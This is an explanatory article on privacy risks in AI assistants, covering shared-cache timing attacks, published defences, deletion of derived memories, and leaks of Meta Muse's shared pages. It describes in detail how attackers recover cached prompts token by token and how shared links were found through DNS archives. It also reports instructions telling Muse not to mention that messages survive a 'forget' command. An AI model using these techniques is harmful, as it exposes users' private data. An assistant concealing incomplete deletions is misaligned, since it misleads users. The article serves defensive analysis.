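Suppose another business shares a cache with the clinic and knows the standard text that the clinic's software places before a patient's notes. The business sends that text followed by "Takes medication for asthma", then tries other conditions. The server responds slightly faster to the version ending in "depression", because more of that version matches text it has already processed for Ms Adeyemi.

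Timing also lets an attacker recover a longer secret piece by piece. If each of ten positions has 100 plausible words, guessing the whole phrase at once could take 10²⁰ (100¹⁰) attempts. Guessing one word at a time takes at most 1,000 (100 × 10), because timing confirms each word before the attacker moves on to the next.

The match has to start at the first token, so the attacker must know or guess everything that comes before the secret. A patient's name or a random session code near the top of the context would block the attack until the attacker recovered it. The victim's text must also still be in the cache.

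PromptPeek, an attack published in 2025, reconstructs prompts token by token. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) summarizes tests of the attack with up to 1,000 simultaneous users. The length of prompt that PromptPeek could recover stayed roughly the same up to about 200 users, then fell because the server ran short of memory and discarded cached text sooner.

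Two related attacks also had high success rates. EarlyBird, which its developers tried on open-source and commercial services, recognised 99% of cached texts and mistook 0.3% of uncached texts for cached ones. In a medical setting, InputSnatch recovered 62% of texts exactly.

### Timing on a busy server

An attacker has to pick out a small saving of time from all the other reasons a reply may be fast or slow. Abu Bakar measured how well this works on a live server running an eight-billion-parameter model, with real users' requests arriving throughout. The test timed a text that was new to the server, then timed it again once it was in the cache. The strength of the signal is

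d = (average time for new text − average time for cached text) / typical spread of the times

Abu Bakar repeated the test while up to eight programs sent the server extra requests. The last column of the table applies the paper's formula for majority voting, in which an attacker makes nine independent comparisons and accepts the more frequent result.

| Programs sending extra requests | Signal strength d | Comparisons in which cached text was faster | Majority of nine comparisons correct |
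|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 79.0% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% | 71% |

Random guessing would give 50% in each of the last two columns. Nearly all of the loss came with the first two programs, and the later differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The weaker signal matters most for long secrets. To recover ten words, an attacker needs at least ten correct verdicts in a row. With nine comparisons per verdict, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 78% without the extra requests and about 10% with two programs running. Repeating a comparison is also harder than the formula assumes, because the attacker's own first guess may enter the cache and make every repeat come back fast.

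Abu Bakar emphasises that heavy traffic doesn't remove the leak. On a server spread over two machines, the signal fell from 3.42 to 0.51 under load, still more than twice the value for the single machine running two programs. In another experiment, the signal was weakest when other requests overlapped with about 61% of the test, and it partly recovered when they overlapped with all of it. Two small trials with different server software were inconclusive. An attacker could also wait until traffic is low.

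### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each customer. An operator can get the same effect by mixing a secret value for each customer into the cache's index, so that identical texts from different customers no longer match. KVGov, a system for governing shared caches, separates customers cryptographically. The KVGov paper confirms that the timing difference can be large, with cached requests taking about 22% as long as new ones on one system and 9% on another, but it leaves long trials against real attackers to later work.

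Separate caches make the server process the same text again for every customer, even if it is a public document or a standard set of instructions. SafeKV tries to avoid this by isolating only the text that a classifier marks as sensitive. Sensitive text that the classifier misses stays exposed, and the server still has to process harmless text again for each customer if the classifier marks it by mistake.

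Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, instead looks for signs of an attack by counting how many different continuations people have tried after the same sensitive text. An attacker guessing the next word has to try many more than ordinary users do. Once the count passes a limit, the server still uses the cache, but a gateway delays the whole reply until a reply to uncached text would normally arrive. Mirage keeps the count per text rather than per account, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

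| Defence | Protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | No matches between customers | About 45% longer median wait for the first token, with a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load |
| SafeKV | Stopped over 94% of attacks on average | 11.7% longer wait for the first token, down from 50.4%, with a 235-billion-parameter model |
| KVGov | No matches between customers | No comparable figure |
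| Mirage | Reduced three published attacks to nearly the success rate of guessing | Delays only for sensitive texts that someone is probing |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different servers and models, and mostly from the systems' developers. Yan and Zhang also report that Mirage handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as defences based on isolation.

Mirage's guarantee assumes that an attacker needs many guesses to find the secret, but a medical fact may take only a few. An attacker who suspects that Ms Adeyemi's medication treats one of ten common conditions needs at most ten guesses, which might stay within the limit. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the system doesn't hide what the earliest guesses reveal. Mirage also doesn't monitor text that it has rated as public, so private text that it rates as public by mistake is unprotected. When an attacker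 triggers the delay, genuine users of the same text also have to wait.

### Who shares a cache at the clinic

According to Anthropic's prompt caching documentation, organisations don't share caches, so another business couldn't use this attack against the clinic on Anthropic's platform. But the clinic's patients all reach the model through the clinic's account, so different patients' requests may share a cache.

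That still gives Mr Lind little opportunity. If the software puts his own records ahead of his message, his context stops matching Ms Adeyemi's before he can add a guess. An employee with direct access to the clinic's account, or an attacker who had taken over one of its agents, is a greater risk because either could write the whole prompt. Putting agents in separate workspaces would help on platforms that keep a separate cache for each workspace. A group of clinics that runs its own model server has to set up that separation itself.

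Cached text usually expires within minutes or hours. Copies that last longer are a bigger problem when Ms Adeyemi asks the clinic to delete something.

### Deleting a record but not its summary

The Workday study *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* compared extraction from original messages and from condensed ones. It also tested whether information can still be extracted after a user asks an assistant to forget it. The researchers planted random codes in 50 chat histories, deleted the codes in different ways and then tried to extract them. The table shows the share they could still recover.

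| What the deletion covered | Gemma 3 12B, original words | Gemma 3 12B, key facts | Gemma 3 12B, one-sentence summaries | GPT-4o mini, original words | GPT-4o mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 19% | 70% | 20% |
| Original text only | 0% | 21% | 19% | 0% | 22% |
| Original text and everything written from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original text had no effect when the memory also held key facts or summaries, because the codes in those condensed versions remained. The rates in those columns start lower because condensing the text had already removed most of the codes.

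An operator who condenses memories therefore makes extraction harder but creates copies that remain after a simple deletion. This protection also varies between models. With one-sentence summaries, the average extraction rate in the study's larger test fell to 2% on GPT-4o mini but only to 27% on Gemma. Retrieving more entries made no difference with condensed memories, because a code that is no longer in the store can't be retrieved.

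The researchers tried three ways of cleaning the condensed copies, and all of them worked. The system could rewrite the summary from the cleaned conversation, remove the code everywhere and drop any entry left empty, or replace the code with a marker. The choice matters more for real records. A clinic can rewrite a summary this way only if it still has the conversation. Replacing the name of Ms Adeyemi's drug with a marker would leave the words "for depression" next to it.

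Random codes are also much easier to delete than facts, because the software can search for the exact string. A summary might say that Ms Adeyemi's evening tablets make her drowsy, and a search for the drug's name or for "depression" would miss it. The test for leftover data would miss it too, because it counted only exact matches. The researchers did not examine what remains in embeddings or caches.

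### Information that outlives the original

To find rewritten copies, the software needs a record of where each one came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes linking each message the model writes to the earlier messages it used. When a user deletes a message, the software follows these links and deletes whatever the model derived from it, including text in other conversations. At the clinic, the links might run from the medication note to a monthly summary, then to a message to the billing agent, and then to the billing agent's own record.

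As with information-flow labels, software that assumes everything in the context influenced the answer will delete too much. If the scheduler retrieves all three of Ms Adeyemi's records for every request, the software will treat every new record as dependent on the medication note. Deleting the note would then also delete the record that says her check-up is now on Tuesday. Rewriting the new records without the note would preserve the appointment, but the clinic would have to pay for the extra processing and check the results.

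In an example from Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* (October 2026), as described in the Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026), an assistant reads a personal email and saves a summary for later work. The user deletes the email, but details about salary or family remain in the assistant's memory and could reach an outsider. The report calls this leftover information "derived knowledge" or a "ghost".

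The Google report recommends that developers prevent assistants from reusing deleted information through their memory, but it doesn't show how well any method does this. According to a summary on a Korean forum for programmers, *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026), the 116-page report came out of a workshop in New York in November 2025. It lists 51 open problems and contains no performance measurements. Its main design proposal is a policy engine that checks an agent's actions in advance. Such a check could stop a leftover summary from leaving the system, but it wouldn't delete the summary.

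Complying with a deletion request can also be a legal obligation. *The second half of harness design* (2026) points out that European Union law gives people a right to erasure under certain conditions, but that the information may already have spread to several agents' memories, caches and backups. A clinic that has trained a model on the conversation would also have to deal with the model's weights.

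The same paper raises the question of whether limits on the use of data still apply once an agent turns it into summaries and indexes. If Ms Adeyemi agreed to let the clinic use her history for scheduling, a research agent shouldn't be able to use a summary of it just because the summary is a new document. To prevent this, the clinic would have to attach the original conditions to every derived copy.

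Corrections have to reach these copies too. *The second half of harness design* describes an agent that saves an unverified explanation of some research data, which other agents cite until they treat it as established. Similarly, if a doctor rules out a diagnosis that the clinic's assistant had recorded as possible, correcting the original note won't change a summary that already lists the diagnosis as confirmed.

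### What Muse's "forget" command leaves

Meta's personal assistant Muse raises the opposite problem, because the original can outlive the copy derived from it. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud. Every hour, Muse uses chats, messages and emails to update its files about the user and the people in the user's life. Meta says users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned.

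TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that a command to delete information from the agent's files doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user gave it. According to internal instructions that TIME reviewed, the agent is not supposed to mention that the original messages may remain visible in the chat. This differs from hiding a message but keeping it on file, because the user can still see the message. TIME based this finding on the instructions, not on a test of what the command deletes from the files.

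Keeping the message could also undo the deletion. Muse analyses each day's conversations at night, according to TIME. If that analysis includes a message whose contents the user has already asked Muse to forget, Muse could save the same fact again. A reliable "forget" command would have to remove the message or mark it so that later analysis skips it.

Muse also makes a kind of copy that leaves the isolated machine. Its instructions describe agents on many machines teaching each other through "shared lessons" stripped of names and other identifying details. One example is a lesson about when a reminder is most persuasive. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another's.

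The instructions leave the agent to remove identifying details, but a rare illness may identify someone even without a name. A user who later asks Muse to forget that illness would have no obvious way to withdraw the lesson.

### Public links to private conversations

Users can also create copies by sharing a conversation. In October 2026, the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 links to conversations and other pages that Muse users had shared. Anyone with a link could generally open the page in a browser without an account (TechSpot, *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats*, 2026).

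Muse put each conversation's title and a random identifier in the hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. An invented example from Claroc begins with "home-sale-budget" and eight random characters. If those characters are hexadecimal digits, there are about 4.3 billion (16⁸) possible combinations, so an outsider would be unlikely to guess them.

When someone opens a link, the browser looks up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Some security companies collect these lookups in searchable archives, mainly to investigate attacks. Claroc searched one archive for the domain that Muse used and got a list of links it could open, so it didn't have to guess them. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "it took one query", although they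 had expected it to take real effort.

The researchers opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but some contained a loan application, a company's revenue review for its chief executive or a staff holiday calendar with names. Claroc did not ask the people involved whether they had meant to make the pages public, and it found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages. The figure of 6,800 is therefore a count of links, not of sensitive disclosures. It excludes any link that nobody had opened or whose lookup the archive had missed.

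Muse had asked search engines not to index the shared pages, but that request doesn't restrict access and has no effect on DNS archives. Memory isolation didn't protect the pages either, because an agent completely separated from other users' agents could still publish a page that anyone could read.

According to *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026), Claroc reported the problem to Meta on October 8 and published its findings on October 18. Ars Technica covered them on October 20, and Meta told the publication that it would suspend sharing and review how people could discover the links. On the same day, none of 40 previously open pages could still be reached.

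Closing the pages did not remove every copy. The hostnames remain in the DNS archives, and a title such as "loan application" next to a company's name can be revealing by itself. Claroc also found more than 75 Muse pages saved on urlscan.io, a public service that scans websites.

Putting the identifier after the hostname would have kept it out of DNS lookups, which don't include the rest of the address, but links can also reach the public in other ways. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had published links to shared Grok conversations on its website and left them open to search engines, seemingly without users' knowledge. At least one conversation contained a password. Search engines later indexed shared Claude conversations too. Varonis' *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure* points out that a crawler needs to fetch a page only once for its identifier to end up in a search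 index.

Cornelißen recommends requiring a login, or using links that expire or that the user can revoke. A login gives the strongest protection, because finding the address is not enough to open the page. It also lets the software apply the same audience rule to a shared page as to a group chat. If Ms Adeyemi names her brother as the only reader, the software can check whether he may see each record on the page. Under that rule, a page with a public link could include only public records.
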